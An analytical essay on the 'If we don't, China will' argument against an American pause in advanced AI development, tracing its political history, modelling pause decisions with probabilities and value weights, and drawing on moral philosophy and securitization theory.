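# "If we don't, China will": how the argument works in decisions about pausing AI

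## The argument, its terms and its history

"If we don't, China will" is a common reply to proposals that the United States slow down or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence. People who give this reply may agree that such systems could be dangerous. They argue that if the United States held back, Chinese developers would build the systems anyway, and the United States would face the same dangers while behind China. The reply is one use of the *race framing*, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. Executives, senators and cabinet members have used that framing since about 2017, mostly to oppose rules much milder than a pause.

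In its strongest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI powerful enough to upset the balance between states can be built soon, within years rather than decades.
2. If the United States stops, China will build it.
3. A Chinese lead in such AI would be very bad, for Americans and for other democracies.
4. So an American pause gives up the lead and prevents nothing.

Hardly anyone states the whole argument at once. A Microsoft executive gave the second premise to a Vox reporter in 2023, saying that Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly" (reprinted in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the third in an essay that year: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (excerpted in buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world*). Vice President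 JD Vance combined the two, more tentatively, in a 2025 podcast interview with the columnist Ross Douthat (listed by Metacast as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too and Americans might then end up enslaved to Chinese-run AI.

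Opponents describe the argument in much the same way. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, summed it up in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* as the claim that if we slow down, China won't, and authoritarian AI wins. He then called it "complete BS." The two sides therefore largely agree on what the premises are but disagree about whether they are true.

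The third premise is strongest when it rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems can at some point do most of the work of AI research themselves. From then on, each advance by the leader speeds up the next, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, or missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Finally, it can easily neutralize its opponents and shut down every other AI program. Some adherents expect AI of this kind between 2026 and 2029.

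The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds the system will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast this doctrine with an "extinction doctrine," whose adherents expect much the same speed and power but think that humans will lose control. If those adherents are right, it matters much less which country builds the system first.

A person can hold the third premise without accepting the dominance doctrine. Someone who expects AI to bring only a large economic and military advantage can still think a Chinese lead would be very bad. But they would see it as a setback that a big enough gain in safety might justify, rather than the permanent defeat the dominance doctrine describes.

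### Terms

A *pause* means deliberately stopping or slowing the development of more capable AI. It is *unilateral* if only one country does it, as when Congress bans the largest training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and Beijing does nothing. It is *mutual* if both countries do it, as when they agree on a cap and keep to it. It is *conditional* if it depends on what the other country does, as with an American ban that lapses if inspectors find a forbidden run in China. The argument as it stands applies only to a unilateral pause. Someone using it against a mutual or conditional pause has to add that China would refuse the deal, or would cheat and get away with it.

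A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks it 70 percent likely that China would carry on alone has a credence of 0.7 in the second premise. A *value weight* is how good or bad a person considers an outcome, whatever its probability. Two people can share that credence of 0.7 while one regards second place as a lost market and the other as the end of self-government. Both may oppose a pause, but evidence about Chinese laboratories bears only on their credence.

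An action's effect is measured against the *counterfactual baseline*, or baseline, which is what would happen without the action. A pause that delays an American system from 2030 to 2032 appears to add two years of safety if nobody else would have had such a system before 2032, but very little if a Chinese company would have finished one in 2030 anyway.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state that could disable every other country's nuclear forces before anyone fired would have one. People expect such a lead to come from *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, or *superintelligence*, which far exceeds them.

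Some critics object to the word "race" itself. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, did so in the same Vox article in which the Microsoft executive appeared. As CSET's *The case for slowing down AI* summarizes her point, the first to cross the finish line wins a race, and AI development does not work like that. The dominance doctrine does provide a finish line of sorts, the moment when a lead becomes permanent, but without the doctrine it is hard to say what would count as winning.

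### Uses of the argument, 2017 to 2026

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim (2026) traced how the technology industry came to use the race framing, and one of them retells much of the study in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Their account begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense circles noticed immediately. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that put the coming contest on a par with the space race.

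The first prominent uses of the argument opposed restrictions on technology companies and had nothing to do with dangerous AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A press photographer captured his private notes, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, quotes. They included an answer in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." As in the later argument, the restraint would bind American companies but not their Chinese rivals. The later argument's first premise is missing, because a case against antitrust law does not need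 AGI.

By 2021 the framing had official standing. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. According to Transformer, the commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Meanwhile, industry lobbyists were citing national security to oppose a set of antitrust bills in the House. Twelve former senior defense officials signed a letter making the same argument. According to the AI Now Institute, *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organizations that were linked to or funded by big technology companies. The White House did not accept this argument. President Biden's July 2021 competition order stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

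The Biden administration used the framing differently in October 2022, when it tried to slow China with export controls on the most advanced chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile account, traces the policy to a growing interest in technological choke points and to the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling computing hardware, which researchers had first discussed as a guard against misuse by anyone. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, officials increasingly believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The controls are hard to reconcile with the second premise, because officials who expect them to work must think that China's progress depends a good deal on what Washington does.

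In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Robert Wright complained in Nonzero that "Because China" had become a standard reply. He objected that Beijing was itself regulating AI strictly, and that a United States that fell into AI-driven chaos while China stayed stable would have lost the contest anyway. Some people who took the dangers very seriously still supported the reply. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that July that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years. In the same testimony, which Abiri (2025) quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argued that an American pause would only hand the technology's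 power to "adversaries who do not share our values."

The argument's next large target was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The slogan stayed the same even though safety testing is much less restrictive than a pause. The argument is weaker against lighter requirements, because a rival gains little from a few weeks of tests.

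In 2025 the argument became federal policy. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race," said the United States should out-innovate China and spare developers European-style rules. The House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. In its AI Action Plan, published that summer, the administration opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Abiri calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that every month of extra speed helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. He sees a comparable bargain in Beijing, though he concedes the evidence there is more circumstantial.

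Some administration officials, however, did not accept the first premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. To officials who share this view, winning means that the rest of the world uses American chips and software, and the United States would lose market share by pausing.

The most direct case so far came on May 21, 2026, when Trump postponed the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press, 2026). The order was modest, a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before releasing them, out of concern about cyberattacks (Semafor, *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity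 order*, 2026). China may not have been the whole reason for the delay. People familiar with the plans told Nextgov that several chief executives could not make it to the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

The delay was also short. By June 2 Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable ones) before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The race framing had held up a voluntary measure for less than two weeks, so it can be overcome in Washington. But it persisted. That same month Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." In September Trump rejected a slowdown that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam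 Altman had by then come to favor, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

### Who promoted the race framing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors found that technology companies used the framing to seek many things, including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in those years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterward started a hedge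 fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

The industry also spent money on persuasion. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favor the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that the fund believes help China.

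These promoters disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic wants to keep the chips out, while Nvidia, which makes them, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. At an event covered by Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country," while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Both appealed to the national interest, and both recommended what suited their own companies. If the same framing can support both selling the chips and withholding them, it cannot do much to settle policy, and the choice must depend mainly on other beliefs about how China would respond.

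It is harder to establish how much this lobbying achieved. The evidence that it works comes mostly from people who watch it. Andreessen has said that the same official can be hostile to technology companies in one conversation and, once China comes up, talk about the need for them to win (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works," but he also co-wrote the study, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Nobody has shown that a given vote or contract would have gone the other way without the framing. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that state actors and policy pundits largely drive the talk of an AI cold war, because they regard AI as key to national security. Industry and the state could both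 have promoted the idea, given that the 2021 commission brought officials and executives together, but this finding makes it less likely that industry simply invented the race and convinced officials of it.

There are interests on both sides. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded work at CSET and RAND, two of the institutions the study credits with shaping Biden's China policy. The article also acknowledges that some promoters of the race framing sincerely believe it.

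Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the framing "a really convenient narrative" because it makes regulation, or a pause to consider ethics, look like losing. The institute reprints her remarks under the title *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*. She is right that the framing is convenient, but convenient claims can be true. Listeners should give less weight to testimony from a speaker with a stake in the matter, which is different from believing the opposite. Suppose a lobbyist would say "China will build it" with probability 0.9 if that were true, and also with probability 0.9 if it were false. A listener should multiply the odds of the claim by the ratio of those two numbers, which is 1. If the listener gave the claim a probability of 0.5 beforehand, it should stay at 0.5, and neither the lobbyist's pay nor his confidence should change it.

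In 2017, *The New Yorker* later reported, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of the project, but Altman's wish for funding has no bearing on whether the project existed.

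American talk of a race can affect what China does. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If enough of them lose that argument, the second premise becomes truer than when Americans first asserted it.

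## What a pause is compared with if the outcome is treated as inevitable

People who want the United States to pause usually compare the risk that American laboratories will build a system that escapes human control with the expectation that, if those laboratories stop, nobody will build one, at least for a while. On this view, the remaining question is whether the danger is large enough to justify stopping.

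If China will build the system anyway, the danger arises even if American laboratories stop. A pause then decides only who builds the system, and few Americans would choose China.

Someone can argue "If we don't, China will" without disputing how dangerous AI is. They dispute what building it should be compared with. Americans who build the system add all of the risk compared with a world in which nobody has it, but none compared with a world in which China has built it. They may even reduce the risk if they are more careful than China.

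Some people who call AI inevitable mean that nobody will pause. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often described the technology as unavoidable. It argues that Senator Richard Blumenthal shared this belief when he told advocates of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." But his prediction is partly about Congress, where he has a vote, and it doesn't show that a pause would fail if Congress passed one.

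Others mean that the system would arrive even if the United States did pause, and only this claim supports "if we don't, China will." Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defended it. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, that its economic and military value is enormous, and that nobody has a way to enforce a ban. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would therefore keep going. (He has since come to favor a slowdown.)

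### A model of the risk

We can describe the disagreement using four probabilities. Three are risks of *catastrophe*, which here means loss of human control over AI, or harm on a similar scale, that affects every country no matter who built the system.

- a is the risk if the United States continues. It covers everybody's systems, including any that China builds alongside.
- c is the risk if the United States pauses and China builds the system in the meantime.
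- s is the risk if the United States pauses and the pause holds. It is not zero, because somebody may still build the system later, though with more time to prepare.
- q is the *continuation probability*, the chance that China builds the dangerous system during an American pause.

Under a pause, the risk is c with probability q, and s otherwise. That makes qc + (1 − q)s altogether, so a pause lowers the risk by

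a − qc − (1 − q)s

This comes to zero when q(c − s) = a − s, which gives the break-even point:

q* = (a − s) / (c − s)

When c is larger than s, a pause lowers the risk if q is below q* and raises it if q is above q*.

If a = 0.15, c = 0.20 and s = 0.05, for example, the break-even point is 0.10 / 0.15, or two-thirds. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real values, but they reflect a common assumption among people who use the argument, that a Chinese system would be the more dangerous one.

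| q | Risk with a pause | Change from 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | up 0.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | down 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | down 0.07 |

Two people can therefore agree on every risk and still disagree about the pause, because one thinks China will go ahead and the other thinks it only might. The argument can fail even if China probably will. With q at 0.6, the pause still lowers the risk by 0.01.

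The argument's conclusion was that a pause prevents nothing. When China is certain to build the system (q = 1), that is exactly right only if c equals a. The pause does harm if c is larger than a and helps if c is smaller.

The formula covers only the risk of catastrophe. A full comparison must also include the loss from coming second without a catastrophe (the winner's advantage, W) and how bad a catastrophe would be (C).

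### What "China will" leaves out

The phrase "If we don't, China will" gives no timeframe. When a user called DMMF asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why so many people took the claim for granted, one person replied that China very likely couldn't do it in a year but probably could in a century if left alone.

So q depends on the length of the pause. Suppose, again with an invented number, that in each year of an American pause China has a 20 percent chance of finishing the system if it has not already done so. Then q is 0.20 for a one-year pause, 0.49 for three years, 0.67 for five and 0.89 for ten. With the risks above, pauses shorter than about five years lower the risk and longer ones raise it. This calculation is too simple, because s also depends on the length. A one-year pause leaves little time to learn anything, so s would be closer to a. But the example shows why someone can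 consistently support a short pause and oppose a long one.

*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate about pausing, describes the "surgical pause," a proposal built on this point. If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years, spend the time on safety, and still finish first. During that pause, q is close to zero. But as Alexander says, nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to appear, or how long the lead is.

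A pause can also be useful when it only delays the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a better one replaces it. A slower pace therefore allows more safety research at every level of capability, and some of that research could help whoever eventually builds the system. If the extra time brought c down from 0.20 to 0.12, a pause would lower the risk by 0.03 even if q were 1.

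Delay has drawbacks too. Alexander points out that chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends companies may make one sudden jump instead of several small steps, with less chance to find mistakes on the way. Safety researchers also learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. He gives AI about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but he thinks a world without AI would more likely than not face ruin or steep decline from other causes within a century. He concludes that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot and that very long ones are dangerous.

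Finally, c need not be larger than a, though there are reasons to expect it to be. Chinese developers might take fewer precautions, and the American companies that care most about safety would be idle. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, expected the least cautious researchers to move to laboratories in countries that had not paused. But a Chinese system built during an American pause might come later than an American one would have, after more safety research, and its builders might hurry less with no American rival close behind.

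### Whether AI development is an arms race

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's risks, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not a classic arms race. In a classic arms race, two countries both buy weapons and neither gains on the other, but either would lose if it stopped. Each could still, at least in theory, get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move even for the country that finishes first.

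Grace lists other things that change the game:

- how much safety a slower pace buys
- how far one side's safety work protects everyone
- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster
- how much the danger grows when another party speeds up
- how others respond

Most of these correspond to something in the model. The first is the gap between a and s. The second can lower c, because China could use American safety research that was published or handed over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of such weapons.

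Grace's analogy is a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that they should sprint first because they can do it more carefully than Bob.

If Bob is certain to sprint (q = 1), standing still doesn't keep anyone dry, which is a problem for the analogy. Grace replies that we are not in this situation, because people can talk to each other, make commitments and check that others keep them.

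But the analogy supports a better reply, which works even if nobody can stop Bob, because a second sprinter puts more weight on the ice. If China will build the system whatever the United States does, the United States is choosing whether there will be one dangerous system or two. Suppose an American system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one 20 percent, and that the two risks are independent. If both countries build, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. If only China builds, it is 20 percent. An American pause would lower the risk by eight percentage points, even though China is certain to continue and its system is twice as risky.

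Anyone who uses the argument has to explain why this arithmetic is wrong. The best answer is that an American system would reduce the danger from the Chinese one. It might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage that could be used to stop the Chinese program, or it might produce safety methods and defenses that protect everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it on safety at the critical moment. Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

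They object that this plan assumes too much. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States finished. Afterward, China would have to submit, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. This last assumption matters most here, because a lead reduces the risk from the American system itself only if it is used for safety. Using the lead this way also means slowing down while ahead, so Aschenbrenner's plan includes something like the surgical pause. His disagreement with people who want a pause is partly about timing.

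### If the risk comes anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no country's interest. They consider the objection that if a rival is racing, most of the danger exists whatever a country does. Joining the race would then add only a little danger and make domination by the rival much less likely.

The paper takes no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race "no matter what happens." Its illustrative payoffs favor racing in that case, because a country facing a racing rival gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it does not. The paper adds that these payoffs may understate the case against racing, since human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. Accounting for that difference might reverse the result.

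They answer that this certainty is unrealistic. Nobody is guaranteed to race, and a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, partly because the rival has less to fear and partly because deterrence and agreements remain available. They also doubt that a race to AGI had begun when they wrote. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download.

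This is a good answer to someone who means "China will" literally, but a weaker one to someone who means "China very probably will," because q can be less than 1 without being below the break-even point, whether that is two-thirds or some other value.

People who use the argument can fairly say that by "will" they mean "very probably," since people commonly say "will" about things that are 90 percent likely, and listeners accept this. They can also give reasons for a high estimate, as several people who answered DMMF did. These respondents wrote that China invests heavily in AI and has many engineers, and that its government already uses AI to keep power at home. Leaders who understood the dangers might want the technology anyway, as people who seek power often have. One respondent thought that a struggling China might hurry more if it believed it had only a short time to win.

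Even opponents of racing accept much of the argument for inevitability over a long enough period. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They also cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those projects could have afforded today's largest training runs. During a very long pause, somebody else might continue development even if China didn't.

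Anyone who compares a pause with a world free of the danger also makes an assumption about q, which is that it equals 0. That is harder to justify than 0.9, which is another point in the defenders' favor.

Suppose q is 0.9. With the numbers used earlier, a pause raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.035, but this result depends heavily on c. If a Chinese system built during the pause is only as dangerous as carrying on would be, so that c is also 0.15, the pause lowers the risk by 0.01. A reasonable person might refuse to make a large sacrifice for such a small gain, but the pause would not do the harm that the argument is supposed to show. A high q can make a pause nearly useless, but the argument also needs a claim about Chinese carelessness to show that a pause increases the risk.

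### "Someone else would do it anyway"

People also use this reasoning to justify their own choices. An engineer who thinks a project is dangerous may join it anyway, reasoning that someone else would take the job. Philosophers have discussed this excuse for decades, usually with weapons research as the example.

The best-known case is from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of supporting the family on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man tells him that the laboratory will exist whether or not he joins, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who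 has no such scruples and would push the research faster.

In the model's terms, Williams sets q at 1 and makes c larger than a. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, should therefore tell George to accept. Williams says a utilitarian would find this answer obvious, but he doubts that it is right.

Williams rejects *negative responsibility*, his term for the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, it makes no difference whether George advances the research or allows someone else to. Williams thinks this leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for our own acts, which matters to most people. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and Williams thinks that demanding he drop it whenever another person's plans make that useful attacks his integrity.

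In a second case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one himself. Williams accepts that shooting the one may be right, though not obviously so. But if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative," the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase." The deaths would result from Jim's refusal in the sense that he could have prevented them, but the killers would still be the men who chose to shoot.

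If China built a dangerous system during an American pause, Chinese leaders would be responsible for that decision. The United States also has a choice about whether to pause, even when an American says that China leaves it none.

Williams shows that a fixed outcome does not excuse the person who brings it about, but he does not show that refusing makes anyone safer. He notes that the captives have no interest in Jim's integrity, and people threatened by a catastrophe would have no more interest in America's. I think his argument is therefore stronger for the engineer than for the government, because an engineer who refuses is keeping a personal commitment, while a government that refuses is taking a risk on behalf of everyone it represents.

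Jonathan Glover, who is more sympathetic to judging acts by their results, took up the excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It." His examples include a scientist who develops chemical weapons and British arms sales to South Africa. He begins by arguing that someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so anyone who took such a job could say that it made no difference.

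Glover separates this excuse from a similar one, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He answers the second with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. A company that adds a little to the pressure on everyone else to hurry is in much the same position.

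The story doesn't help with the weapons scientist, whose replacement would do all of the harm, so Glover looks for side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and is free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these *spirals*. For example, when people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people abandon it.

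Such effects often defeat the excuse, but not always. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job, and Glover would then accept that result. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, summarizes his view as holding that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. Glover rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through me, because other people may suffer if someone refuses to take part in a wrong. He says we can admire someone who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake.

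Williams and Glover thus disagree about what to do when the outcome is fixed. But the outcomes in their examples are fixed in ways that the outcome of a decision about a pause is not. George's laboratory has one vacancy, which either he or his rival will fill, whereas China can build an AI system even if the United States continues to develop its own.

George is also an obscure young chemist. Williams sets aside the possibility that others would follow George's example, because George holds no public position and the others' motives are probably already settled. Glover allows that a refusal by someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, though an unknown scientist's would not. The country with the leading AI companies is more like Russell than George, and its refusal could change q.

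## How security language raises the cost placed on a Chinese lead

Most opponents of a pause think coming second to China would be terrible even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system, and they would accept some extra risk of catastrophe to avoid it. To represent their view, the model has to include how much they value each outcome as well as how likely it is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the contest as a game between two states and measures every outcome against a safe win, which counts as 1. The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse a safe second place is than a safe win. If W is 0, second place is as good as first, and if W is 1, it is worth nothing. The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured in the same units, so a C of 5 means that a catastrophe is as bad as five safe wins are good. C can exceed 1 because human extinction could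 be far worse than any strategic gain is good.

For an American deciding about a pause, the outcomes then have these values:

- a safe American win: 1
- a safe Chinese win: 1 − W
- a catastrophe: −C
- a pause that holds and ends safely: 1

One more probability is necessary. Let m be the chance that the United States wins if both countries continue. Continuing is then worth

(1 − a)(1 − (1 − m)W) − aC

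and pausing is worth

q[(1 − c)(1 − W) − cC] + (1 − q)[(1 − s) − sC]

Suppose again that a = 0.15, c = 0.20 and s = 0.05, and that m = 0.8. Roussel and colleagues also put the risk from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers. The other numbers are still invented. If q is 0.5, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to 12.5 percent, but it also raises the chance of coming second safely from 17 percent to 40 percent.

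Whether that is a good trade depends on W and C. A pause is better only if C exceeds about 8.2 when W is 1, or about 1.8 when W is 0.3. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in their more complicated model, where a smaller winner's advantage means a catastrophe doesn't have to be as harmful for a pause to be better.

| q | C above which a pause is better, if W = 1 | The same, if W = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
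| 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 8.3 |
| 0.7 | no value of C | no value of C |

The last row follows from the break-even point of two-thirds. When q is above that point, a pause makes catastrophe more likely, so the worse someone thinks a catastrophe would be, the more they should oppose the pause. The stakes matter greatly when q is middling, but they cannot justify a pause once q is high enough. An advocate of a pause should therefore answer a confident "China will" by disputing that prediction rather than by describing extinction more vividly.

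They could instead dispute the claim that a Chinese system would be more dangerous. If c is 0.15 rather than 0.20, a pause never raises the risk. With c at 0.15 and q at 0.7, a pause is better if C exceeds about 13 when W is 1, or about 3.3 when W is 0.3.

When m is higher, the United States has a bigger lead and gives up more by pausing. If m were only 0.5, the United States would have a 42.5 percent chance of coming second safely by continuing, against 40 percent by pausing at q = 0.5, so pausing would be better on both counts. A warning that China is about to overtake the United States therefore weakens this part of the case for continuing. Those who give the warning may still be right to oppose a pause, because a rival that close is also more likely to finish during one, which makes q higher.

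The model overstates the risk of pausing by treating China as the winner whenever it builds the system during a pause, although the United States could notice and restart. It also favors pausing in one way, by assigning no downside to a pause that holds, although people would wait longer for whatever benefits the technology brings.

### Declaring a threat to survival

Nobody can look up the value of W. As Roussel and colleagues point out, governments act on the costs they perceive, and much of what Americans say about China and AI is meant to influence that perception.

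Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of *securitization* in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone attempts to securitize an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim. The audience will then tolerate measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of ordinary rules. An analyst therefore asks who declared the threat, to whom, and what the declaration permits.

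Under the theory, a securitized threat can still be real, as Soviet missiles were. But calling something a matter of survival discourages people from weighing it against other things. In ordinary politics, people argue about what value W should have, from 0 to 1, while someone who says that survival is at stake has set it at 1.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied this approach to the United States by analyzing the language of 25 "speech acts," the theory's term for statements that perform an action by being said. Several phrases from the debate about China fit the theory well.

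"Manhattan Project" is one example of security language. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a program in which the government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert where top researchers would work on superintelligence. The phrase also implies that there is no time for a pause, because the original project was a wartime effort to get a weapon before an enemy did, and few people would have proposed stopping it for six months.

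Talk of an AI war has a stronger effect because it affects q as well as W. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" (eschatology is the study of the end of the world) with which the Free World can win the race to AGI, and for military professionals to advise policymakers accordingly. The article also says this philosophy should avert the existential risks that any winner would face. But an enemy in a war does not normally stop fighting because you do, so anyone who accepts the word "war" has partly accepted that China would continue through a pause, before hearing any evidence about China.

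Aschenbrenner had no official position when he warned that the free world's survival was at stake, but he was trying to persuade Washington. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence will be America's "most important national defense project." He also predicted that the companies would soon leak crucial secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the security establishment would regret this more than anything else that decade. If he was right, locking down the laboratories is a modest precaution. He expected the government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He describes a whole political order as being in danger, so W could hardly be below 1.

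*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner's account does more to create a dangerous world than to describe one. That may be true, since Chinese officials can read it too. But a warning can be both provocative and correct, and the objection doesn't establish what coming second would be like.

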